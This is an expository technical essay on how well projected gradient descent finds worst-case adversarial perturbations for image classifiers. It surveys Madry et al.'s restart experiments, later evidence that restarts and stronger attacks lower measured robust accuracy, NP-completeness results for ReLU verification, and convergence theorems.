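# PGD as the universal first-order adversary: how well gradient attacks solve the inner maximization problem

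## The worst-case perturbation problem and the claim made for PGD

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. Each training step requires finding, among all the small changes an attacker could make to an image, the one the classifier handles worst. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the classifier's error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD finds this change about as well as any method that uses only gradients, and they called it a "universal" adversary among such methods.

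If the claim made for PGD is right, a network trained against PGD has been trained against the worst that any first-order attack can do, and testing with PGD fairly measures its robustness. If PGD often misses the worst-case perturbation, both the training and the test are weaker than they look.

### From a classifier to a worst case

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, returns a probability for each class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Most of the evidence about PGD comes from two datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 grey pixels (784 numbers per image), and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (3,072 numbers per image).

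Training adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on an example. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. An attacker tries to raise the loss, which is highest when the network assigns all the probability to a wrong class.

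Small changes to an image can raise the loss a lot. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST that classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. After a single gradient step on each image, which moved no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network classified only 6.4% correctly.

A perturbation set, written *S*, defines "small" by specifying which changes the attacker may make. The usual set lets each pixel move up or down independently by at most a limit epsilon (ε). This set is a cube, called the L-infinity ball of radius ε. Typical limits are 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 out of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10. The set only roughly matches the changes that a person would not care about. It stops making sense when ε is large, because an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which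 removes all the information a classifier needs.

With these pieces Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of robust training as one objective, the saddle-point formulation:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the weights, *x* an image, *y* its correct label, 𝒟 the distribution that the images come from, δ the perturbation and *L* the loss. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem: for one image and a fixed network, find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer minimization is the trainer's problem of finding weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. The attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights, and chooses a new one for every image. Objectives of this kind go back to Abraham Wald, who in the 1930s and 1940s studied statistical decision rules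 that minimize the maximum risk.

This formulation is appealing because a small worst-case loss guarantees that the prediction is robust. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere in the perturbation set, so no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. But this holds only for the true maximum. If a search stops at a perturbation with loss 0.4 and never reaches another with loss 3, the image will look safe even though it is not.

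There are too many possible perturbations to check them all. With ε at 8 brightness levels, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows up to roughly 10^3780 perturbed images. The loss is also not concave, so it can have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one.

### Climbing by gradient signs

What an attacker can compute cheaply is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input: one number per pixel, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Suppose for a moment that the loss were exactly linear, so that a perturbation δ raised it by the sum of *g*ᵢδᵢ over all pixels, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient at pixel *i*. Each pixel would then contribute separately, and the best choice would be obvious: move every pixel by the full ε, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The loss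 would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

So FGSM solves the inner maximization perfectly for a linear loss, and for a real network it solves a straight-line approximation taken at the original image. PGD takes smaller steps, of size α, and recomputes the gradient after each one:

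$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π denotes projection onto the nearest point of the perturbation set. For the L-infinity ball, projection clips each pixel's change to at most ε in magnitude. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. The attacker usually starts from a random point in the set rather than from the image itself. In their MNIST experiments, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01.

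We can run PGD by hand on a two-pixel image. The pixels are 0.5 and 0.3, and the loss is linear, rising by 2 per unit of the first pixel and falling by 1 per unit of the second. The gradient is therefore (2, −1) everywhere, and its sign is (+1, −1). We set the perturbation limit ε to 0.1 and the step size α to 0.04, and start at the unperturbed image.

| Step | Perturbation before clipping | After clipping | Rise in loss |
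|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) | 0.12 |
| 2 | (0.08, −0.08) | (0.08, −0.08) | 0.24 |
| 3 | (0.12, −0.12) | (0.10, −0.10) | 0.30 |

A fourth step changes nothing, because clipping puts the perturbation back at (0.10, −0.10). The perturbed image is (0.6, 0.2), and 0.30 is the true maximum, since 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.30. FGSM would have reached the same corner in one step. A random start also leads there. From (−0.06, 0.02), for example, PGD reaches the corner in four steps.

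When the loss is curved, the result of PGD can depend on where it starts. Keep ε and α, and let the rise in loss be 10δ₁δ₂ + 0.2(δ₁ + δ₂). Starting from (0.05, 0.03), both gradients are positive and PGD reaches the corner (0.1, 0.1), where the rise is 0.14. Starting from (−0.05, −0.03), both gradients are negative and PGD ends at (−0.1, −0.1), where the rise is only 0.06. That corner is a local maximum because every small allowed change lowers the loss, even though the loss is higher at the opposite corner. A single run of PGD may end there, so the standard remedy is the random restart, which runs the attack again from a new random point and keeps the best result.

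A trained network's loss over thousands of dimensions could have a huge number of such corners and peaks, some far higher than the rest. The claim made for PGD is that in practice their heights are fairly similar.

### A measurement, a conjecture and a promise

The claim has three parts, which later papers tend to conflate. The first is a measurement. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points around MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, up to 100,000 for a single image, and found that the runs ended at widely separated local maxima with very similar losses. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

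Madry et al. conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only loss values and gradients with respect to the input, will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does.

If the conjecture holds, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. Nearly all optimization in machine learning is first-order, so Mądry and colleagues expected this to cover all the attacks then in use. Training against PGD would therefore give general protection. The training procedure relies on Danskin's theorem, a result about the gradient of a maximum.

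The measurement could be right even if the conjecture is wrong, because restarts only sample the places where PGD ends up. If steps along the gradient's sign tend to steer away from some region of the cube, more restarts will not reveal what is there, while a method with a different step rule might reach it. Mądry and colleagues also tested a loss function designed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. On their robust MNIST network, attacking with this loss left 94.0% accuracy, against 93.2% for PGD on cross-entropy with the same 40 steps and one start. On CIFAR-10 the two figures were 46.8% and 45.8%. But they maximized the Carlini–Wagner loss with PGD as well, so the comparison could not show whether a different optimizer would do better.

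There is also a gap between the conjecture, which is about loss, and the promise, which is about correct answers. With ten classes, a network can give the correct class a probability of 0.2 and still predict it if every other class has a lower probability; the loss is then 1.61. At another point in the same perturbation set, the correct class may have a probability of 0.45 and one other class 0.55, so the network is wrong although the loss is only 0.80. An attack that finds the highest loss can therefore miss a point that the network misclassifies.

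To justify considering only first-order attackers, Mądry and colleagues drew an analogy with cryptography. Modern cryptographers require a cipher to resist any attacker whose computation grows at most polynomially with the length of the key, even though an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Similarly, a network might count as secure if it resists every attacker limited to gradients, even if some perturbation that fools it exists.

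The analogy with a polynomial time limit is helpful but loose. A polynomial time limit covers every algorithm that runs within it, whereas a restriction to gradients excludes some attacks that take little compute and does not limit the attacker's effort. An attacker with unlimited gradient queries could search a fine grid of points and find the worst one. To be meaningful, the class also needs a limit on effort, which Mądry and colleagues did not set. They conceded that the computational complexity of many machine learning problems was still poorly understood, and based their argument on the fact that practitioners use first-order methods.

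"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges the main gap in its argument, which is that its experiments could not rule out "the existence of some isolated maxima with much larger function value". It argues that such maxima seem hard to find with gradients, since a very large number of restarts found none. That is a fair reply about what a gradient-based attacker can do, but it does not restore the guarantee in the saddle-point formulation, which covers every perturbation in the set, however the attacker finds it. One version of the paper calls PGD the "optimal" first-order adversary, while another uses "reliable" in the same sentence.

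### Why an attack can only overestimate robustness

A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that checking this exactly is in general computationally intractable, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right.

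A successful attack produces a perturbed image that the network misclassifies, which proves that the network is not robust on that image. A failed attack is inconclusive, because there may be no such perturbation or the attack may have missed it. Measured robust accuracy counts these misses as robust, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that stronger attacks, not yet discovered, may lower the measured figure further. An attack that breaks fewer images does not raise the bound.

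The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD show how far measured robust accuracy can fall under different attacks. In each block below, only the attack changes.

| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | none | 98.8% |
| | FGSM | 95.6% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| | PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
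| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | none | 87.3% |
| | FGSM | 56.1% |
| | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

On MNIST, PGD with more steps and more starts made the network misclassify about 390 more of the 10,000 test digits than a single 40-step run did. This is compatible with the finding that PGD's end points have similar losses, because a small difference in loss is enough to flip the label of a digit near the decision boundary. But the strength of PGD varies considerably with the number of steps and restarts, so accuracy under PGD is hard to interpret unless both are reported.

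Other attacks have since lowered many published robust accuracies. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, recount that AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks released in 2020, gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 defences, and that the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them.

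The 2017 claim is still repeated as settled fact, often without its qualifications. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses PGD to attack two models that answer questions about images. It credits Mądry and colleagues with arguing that PGD is a universal first-order adversary "capable of finding the worst-case perturbation", which is more than the original paper conjectured and leaves out the isolated maxima. *QShield* (Azimi, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers with a simulated quantum component, describes PGD as widely regarded as the strongest attack that uses gradient information. In the next paragraph, it reports that PGD with a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss can underestimate a model's vulnerability, and that a first-order variant that adapts its step size gives a more reliable result.

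## What the random-restart experiments showed

Mądry and colleagues based their claim that PGD is a universal first-order adversary on a few random-restart experiments. Earlier researchers had judged the inner maximization intractable because the loss is far from concave, and had settled for a linear approximation of the loss, like the one behind FGSM. Mądry and colleagues used restarts to test how hard the problem is in practice.

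### Twenty runs, then 100,000

Mądry and colleagues first ran PGD 20 times around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, starting each run at a uniformly random point of the cube and recording the loss after every step. They did this for both ordinary networks and networks they had trained against PGD. The loss climbed similarly from every start and levelled off after a small number of steps. The 20 curves lay close together, more so on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and levelled off at much lower values on the adversarially trained networks.

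They then took five images from each dataset, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each one, and let every run continue until its loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. This also mattered for training, because adversarial training normally runs PGD once per image in each pass over the data, which makes sense only if one run is about as good as another. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in extra restarts during training, since the next pass uses a new random start.

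The narrow range of final losses would be unremarkable if all the runs had reached the same maximum. To check this, Madry et al. measured the straight-line distance and the angle between every pair of end points. The distances were close to those between two random points in the cube, and the angles were close to 90 degrees. Two random points in the MNIST cube are typically about 6.9 apart, while opposite corners are 16.8 apart. In 784 dimensions, the angle between two unrelated perturbations is rarely more than a few degrees from 90.

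Some of that distance may be unimportant, at least on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their robust MNIST network and found that its first layer does little more than compare each pixel with a few thresholds. If a black background pixel stays below the thresholds wherever the attacker moves it, its gradient is exactly zero, and PGD leaves it at its random starting value. Most pixels in an MNIST image are background, so two runs could change the strokes of a digit identically and still end far apart, nearly at right angles, because of random noise left in pixels that don't affect the network's output.

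The loss along the straight line between two end points is better evidence that the peaks are separate. It was convex, highest at the two ends and lower by a constant factor in the middle, though everywhere well above the loss at a random point. If the end points had differed only in pixels that don't affect the loss, it would have been flat. The curved two-pixel loss from the previous section has a similar shape. Along the diagonal between its two peaks, where both pixels change by the same amount *s*, the rise in loss is 10*s*² + 0.4*s*, which is 0.06 at one corner, about zero near the middle and 0.14 at the other corner. One peak is more than twice as high as the other, so a dip between two peaks doesn't imply that they are equally high. The only evidence for equal heights is the histogram of final losses.

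PGD also found some adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them. As ε grew, PGD's perturbations aligned less closely with this gradient.

### What 100,000 starts can rule out

For a restart to reveal a much higher maximum, it has to begin in that maximum's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which PGD climbs to it. Suppose the basin takes up a share *q* of the cube's volume. A uniform start misses it with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* independent starts all miss it with probability

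$$(1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}.$$

The chance that *n* random starts all miss basins covering a fraction *q* of the starting volume is about e^(−*nq*), which falls to 5% when *nq* equals ln 20, or about 3. With 100,000 starts and no outlier, we can say with 95% confidence that the basins of any outlying maxima cover less than about 3 in 100,000 of the starting volume. The same number of starts would miss a basin covering one millionth of the volume about 90% of the time, since e^(−0.1) is 0.905. A 95% chance of hitting it would require about three million starts.

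A basin that fills only three in 100,000 of the cube's volume isn't necessarily negligible, because volume is a poor guide to size in so many dimensions. Suppose PGD reaches a high peak whenever certain pixels start on the correct side of zero, whatever the other pixels do. Each such pixel halves the basin's volume, so 15 of them reduce it to about three in 100,000.

| Pixels that must start on the correct side | Share of the cube | Chance that 20 starts all miss | Chance that 100,000 starts all miss |
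|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 53% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 98% | practically 0 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 99.9% | 5% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | over 99.9% | 91% |

A condition on 20 of MNIST's 784 pixels would be enough to make Mądry and colleagues' largest experiment miss a peak. Real basins surely have messier shapes.

Another attacker running the same attack from uniformly random starts would probably also miss such a peak on any reasonable compute budget. But *q* depends on the attack as well as the network, so a different loss, step rule or choice of starting points could give the same peak a much larger basin.

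The small number of images is a separate weakness that more starts per image can't fix. If 45% of all test images had outlying maxima, five images picked at random would all lack them about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Images far rarer than that can affect robust accuracy. Under 100-step PGD, increasing the number of starts from one to 20 fooled the robust MNIST network on about 250 more of the 10,000 digits. The attack's success on those digits depended on the starting point, and five random digits would include none of them 88% of the time.

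None of the 2017 experiments measured the global maximum, so the histograms cannot show how close the local maxima come to it. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) nonetheless says the finding suggests that the many local maxima are similar to the global maximum.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), researchers used an exact solver to find the smallest perturbation that fools the network for each MNIST test digit. They pointed out that PGD with one random start succeeds exactly when it starts in the basin of some adversarial example, so its success rate on an image equals the share of the perturbation set that those basins cover. They then measured this success rate for vulnerable digits grouped by the size of their smallest fooling perturbation. PGD was very successful when that perturbation was much smaller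 than ε, but its success rate fell sharply as the perturbation approached ε. This happened on all four networks they tested, each trained for a different ε.

So PGD tends to fail on images that are only just vulnerable. The researchers inferred that a network could appear robust to PGD without being robust if training pushed its adversarial examples towards the edge of the perturbation set.

### Similar losses, different labels

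Even if all the PGD runs around an image end at similar losses, they can end in different predictions. In a problem with two classes, the network is right exactly when the loss is below ln 2, or about 0.693. Two runs could end at losses of 0.68 and 0.71, which would fall in the same spike on a histogram. The first leaves the correct class with a probability of 50.7%, so the attack fails, while the second leaves it with 49.2%, so the attack succeeds.

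With ten classes, a loss below 0.693 still guarantees a correct prediction. A loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.303, guarantees a wrong one, because the correct class then has less than a tenth of the probability and some other class must have more. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong, as in the ten-class example of the previous section. A narrow histogram therefore guarantees the same outcome for every restart only when it lies entirely below or entirely above this range.

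For ordinary networks, the outcome of PGD hardly depends on the run. The larger of the two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained kept 4.1% accuracy under PGD with 7 steps and 3.5% with 20, so almost any run fooled it. Adversarial training lowers the final losses, which can bring many images close to the threshold for misclassification, where small differences between runs determine the predicted label.

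The accuracies under PGD in the previous section fit this pattern. On the robust MNIST network, extra steps and restarts together lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Restarts alone, at 40 steps, lowered it by 2.8 points, and extra steps alone, with one start, by 1.4. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues varied only the number of steps. Going from 7 to 20 lowered the accuracy of the larger robust network by 4.2 points and that of a smaller one from 47.1% to 43.7%. They used 20 steps as their hardest test because other settings did not lower accuracy significantly further.

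Extra steps may matter partly because a short run can't always cross the cube. In 40 steps of 0.01, an MNIST pixel can travel 0.4, but the cube is 0.6 wide. If the best place for a pixel is the upper face, a third of random starts put it too far away to get there. A CIFAR-10 pixel can travel 14 brightness levels in seven steps of 2, but the cube is 16 levels wide, so one start in eight is too far away. The 100,000-start experiment avoided this problem by continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The shorter runs used for training and routine tests can stop before they reach the peaks in the histograms.

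The drop from restarts could mean either that the histogram is narrow and straddles the threshold, or that a few lucky starts reach a much higher loss than the rest. We can't tell which from accuracy figures, and average losses don't help much either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the loss at every step of 20-step PGD on two robust networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images. The average loss climbed and levelled off within the 20 steps, as it had in 2017. At ε = 0.1 the two networks ended with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but at ε = 0.2 their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

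Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably separate strong networks from weak ones. The contrast between the losses and the accuracies is smaller than it looks, because he measured them on different perturbation sets. At ε = 0.1, where he measured the losses, the accuracies were similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. He also recorded only one start per image, so his curves confirm that the loss plateaus but cannot show how much it varies between starts.

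### Restarts on other networks

The closest repeat of the histogram experiment gave a different result. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) ran PGD from 10,000 random starts around each of 16 MNIST digits. They had trained their network with clean logit pairing, a fast method that adds a penalty on the network's raw class scores, called logits, and uses no adversarial examples. For some digits, PGD pushed the loss past 2.303, the level that guarantees an error, only from certain starting points. They also plotted the loss on random two-dimensional slices through the cube and found many local maxima.

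Random restarts had a large effect on measured accuracy. Within each row of the table, the step size and number of steps are fixed, and only the number of starts changes. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images in each case, with ε set to 0.3 on MNIST and to 16 brightness levels, twice the usual limit, on the other two datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

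| Network | Accuracy, 1 start | Accuracy, many starts | Number of starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 29.1% | 4.1% | 10,000 |
| MNIST, logit squeezing (a similar penalty) | 39.0% | 5.0% | 10,000 |
| MNIST, trained against PGD | 92.7% | 88.0% | 10,000 |
| MNIST, trained against PGD with a logit penalty | 93.8% | 85.7% | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against PGD | 7.6% | 6.7% | 100 |
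| Tiny ImageNet, trained against PGD aimed at the least likely class | 19.5% | 16.3% | 100 |

The first two networks had almost no robustness, but single runs of PGD overstated it. The default settings of 40 small steps and one start overstated it even more, with scores of 62.4% and 70.6%. The concentration that Mądry and colleagues observed is therefore a property of particular networks, and a different training penalty can destroy it. Restarts had a smaller effect on networks trained against PGD, which is in line with the 2017 result, though the 4.7-point effect on MNIST is not negligible. The fourth row shows that the number of starts can reverse a comparison. With one start, the extra logit penalty seems to make the MNIST network more robust than plain training against PGD does, but with 10,000 starts the network comes out less robust.

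Others have run more restarts on the networks that Mądry's group released as a public challenge. The leaderboard *mnist challenge* lists 92.52% accuracy for 100-step PGD with one start and 89.62% with 50. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, tuned the step size, the update rule and the loss, which lowered the 50-start figure to 89.03%. With 1,800 starts of 1,000 steps each, they reached 88.21%, so the heavier attack broke 82 more digits than the 50 well-tuned starts did. If one start in a thousand breaks an image, the image has a 95% chance of surviving 50 starts but only a 17% chance of surviving 1,800.

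Results on CIFAR-10 were different. A copy of the companion leaderboard, *cifar10 challenge*, lists 47.04% accuracy under 20-step PGD with one start and 45.21% with ten. Gowal and colleagues got to 44.51% with 180 starts of 1,000 steps. They also tried between 20 and 180 starts on four robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that accuracy stopped falling, as one would expect if all starts led to much the same place. But a variant that targets each wrong class in turn found adversarial examples that ordinary PGD had missed, lowering accuracy on the challenge network to 44.05% with the same number of gradient steps. Gowal and colleagues suggest that for some images few starting points lead to a misclassified perturbation, so a few extra restarts hardly improve the odds of finding one.

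*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) tested a defence that adds random noise inside the network. With the noise held fixed during each attack, several restarts left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 essentially unchanged. The researchers took this as a sign that the defence was not masking its gradients, that is, merely making them useless to an attacker. Stable accuracy under restarts does count against the kind of failure that Mosbach and colleagues found, where every additional start had a fair chance of success. It is much weaker evidence that no adversarial examples remain, since accuracy was just as stable on the CIFAR-10 networks where Gowal and colleagues later found more.

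The landscape can also change during training. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, found that in a simple network with random weights, the loss has a single peak when the inputs are small enough, which partly explains the similar losses. They also ran PGD on a practical MNIST network, starting it at points where the loss was lowest. PGD climbed away easily after a few passes of adversarial training, but had significantly more trouble after many passes. The single-peak explanation may therefore not apply well to trained networks.

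The evidence for larger models is thinner and concerns success rates rather than losses. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared two designs of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its original figures averaged the attack's success over several runs. Giving PGD three random starts per input instead raised the success rate on every dataset, including ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Three starts are too few to show how the losses spread, but they did show that single runs had understated these models' vulnerability. The comparison between the designs came out the same with both methods.

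## What can be proved about finding the worst perturbation

A theorem could prove that PGD has found the highest loss, which restart experiments can't do. Known theorems show that no fast method finds the worst perturbation on every network, but that gradient ascent succeeds on some simple networks and for small enough perturbations.

### The attack problem is NP-complete

Many image classifiers use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no ReLU switches between passing on its input and zeroing it, the network's output is linear in the pixels. Over the whole perturbation set, the output consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such a function can have local maxima and saddle points.

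Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that deciding whether some input within given limits drives a ReLU network's output into a given range is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which is time that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would lead to one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

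The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the puzzle is to find values of true and false that satisfy every clause. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not C" becomes 1 − C. For a clause with terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the network computes

$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\big),$$

which is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The sum over *n* clauses reaches *n* only if every clause holds. A fast way to tell whether the output can reach *n* would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

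The original proof had a gap, because a network's inputs can lie between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues added a check on each input to exclude the middle of the range, but an input of 0.5 passes it. If every input is 0.5, the terms of any clause add up to 1.5 and the clause counts as satisfied, so even a contradictory formula would seem to have a solution. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired this step and the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The second repair shows that once we know which ReLUs are active, the remaining problem is linear, so linear programming can quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists. The hard part is choosing among the up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns of *n* ReLUs. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

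The attacker's problem is narrower than the one Katz and colleagues studied, but it is no easier. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier changes its prediction anywhere in an L-infinity ball around an input. The same holds for other norms and for attacks that aim at a particular wrong class. They also showed that finding weights that make a network robust, even on one input, is probably harder still. Under a standard conjecture, that problem would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem in a single step.

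Simplifying the network or the question does little to help:

- Sälzer and Lange found that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness, as are weights restricted to one negative value, zero and one positive value.
- A smaller perturbation set doesn't remove the hardness, since *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves it for any set of inputs that contains an open region, however small.
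- *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible in how its running time depends on the number of inputs.
- Settling for a rough answer may not help either. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) considers the smallest fooling perturbation when size means the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of this size to within a factor of about the logarithm of the number of neurons.

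### What a worst-case result says about trained networks

PGD with a polynomial number of steps and restarts runs in polynomial time, so it must fail on some ReLU networks unless NP problems are much easier than computer scientists believe. But the theorem doesn't identify these networks, and the networks in the proofs encode logic formulas. Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are to arise in practice.

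Trained networks could be much easier to analyze than worst-case ones. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, and their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs. Marro and Lombardi pooled seven attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The smallest fooling perturbation the attacks found was on average only 2% to 5% larger than the one found by an exact solver.

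*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption, that exact verification can remain hard even when random noise disturbs finely tuned weights. Here, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Under this assumption, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all networks that arise this way.

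The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or have at least a tenth of their clauses unsatisfied under every assignment. So for a formula with *m* clauses, the network's highest output is at least *m*/60 above the decision threshold if the formula has a solution and at least *m*/60 below it otherwise. The combined effect of the noise also grows in proportion to *m*, but at a lower rate, so the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^(−*m*/8). The noise is small, though, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that the problem is hard for typical trained networks.

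### A three-pixel loss on which PGD fails

No complexity theory is needed to see PGD fail. Take an image with three pixels, let ε be 0.1, and let the rise in loss be

$$10\cdot\max\big(0,\;\min(\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3)-0.09\big).$$

The maximum is 0.1, at the corner where every pixel goes up by 0.1. If any pixel's change is below 0.09, the loss is flat and its gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move. FGSM returns the original image, and so does PGD if it starts there.

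A random start helps only if all three pixels land above 0.09. Each pixel does so with probability 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, so a start succeeds with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. From such a start, PGD reaches the peak in at most three steps at the earlier step size of 0.04, because each step raises the lowest pixel. But 20 restarts would find the peak only 0.25% of the time, and a 95% chance takes about 24,000 restarts. Each extra pixel in the minimum makes a successful start 20 times less likely.

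A few ReLUs can compute this loss, because min(*a*, *b*) equals *a* − max(0, *a* − *b*). An attacker can find the maximum by evaluating the loss at the cube's eight corners, which a first-order attack is allowed to do. So the conjecture that no first-order attack does much better than PGD can't hold for every network, and has to be limited to the networks that training produces.

A convergence test wouldn't reveal the failure either. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes judging a perturbation by a first-order condition, where smaller values are better and zero is best. PGD scores zero on the flat part of this loss, where the gradient is zero, even though the loss there is the lowest in the cube.

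### Gradient ascent on random networks

Flat regions like this one are unlikely in a wide network with random weights, because the gradient is a sum of many independent contributions that rarely all cancel or vanish. Deng and colleagues, whose experiments on MNIST appeared in the previous section, turned this into the first convergence theorem for the inner problem. Their network has a single hidden layer of *m* units and takes *d* inputs:

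$$f(x+\delta)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\,w_r\cdot(x+\delta)}\big).$$

The softplus function, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of the ReLU. The weights *w*ᵣ are random Gaussian vectors with variance 1/*d*, and each *a*ᵣ is +1/√*m* or −1/√*m* at random. The loss is the squared error (*y* − *f*)², and the perturbation set is the L2 ball of all perturbations with Euclidean length at most ε. PGD here starts at a random point in the ball and follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

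The theorem requires a width *m* of at least order *d*^(5/2), an ε below order 1/(log *m*)², and a step size η below both ε² and order 1/(log *m*)². It also assumes that the prediction error stays away from zero throughout the ball. Then, with high probability, PGD gets within a distance of order √η of a local maximum in at most order 1/η² steps.

The proof follows PGD from the inside of the ball to its surface. Inside, the gradient is never close to zero, so every step raises the loss by an amount proportional to η. On the surface, PGD can only stop where the gradient points straight outward or straight inward. For small ε, the surface's curvature outweighs the network's, so every such point is a clear local maximum or minimum, not a saddle point. The gradient's direction also barely changes across a small ball, so a path that starts at random and follows the gradient reaches the surface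 away from the minima and keeps climbing towards a maximum.

The theorem's conditions are far from those used in practice. If every unspecified constant were 1, an MNIST network would need about 17 million hidden units and ε would have to be below about 0.004. The bound on the number of steps would be about six billion, whereas Mądry and colleagues used 40. The actual constants could be much more favorable, but the theorem doesn't establish that a few dozen steps are enough.

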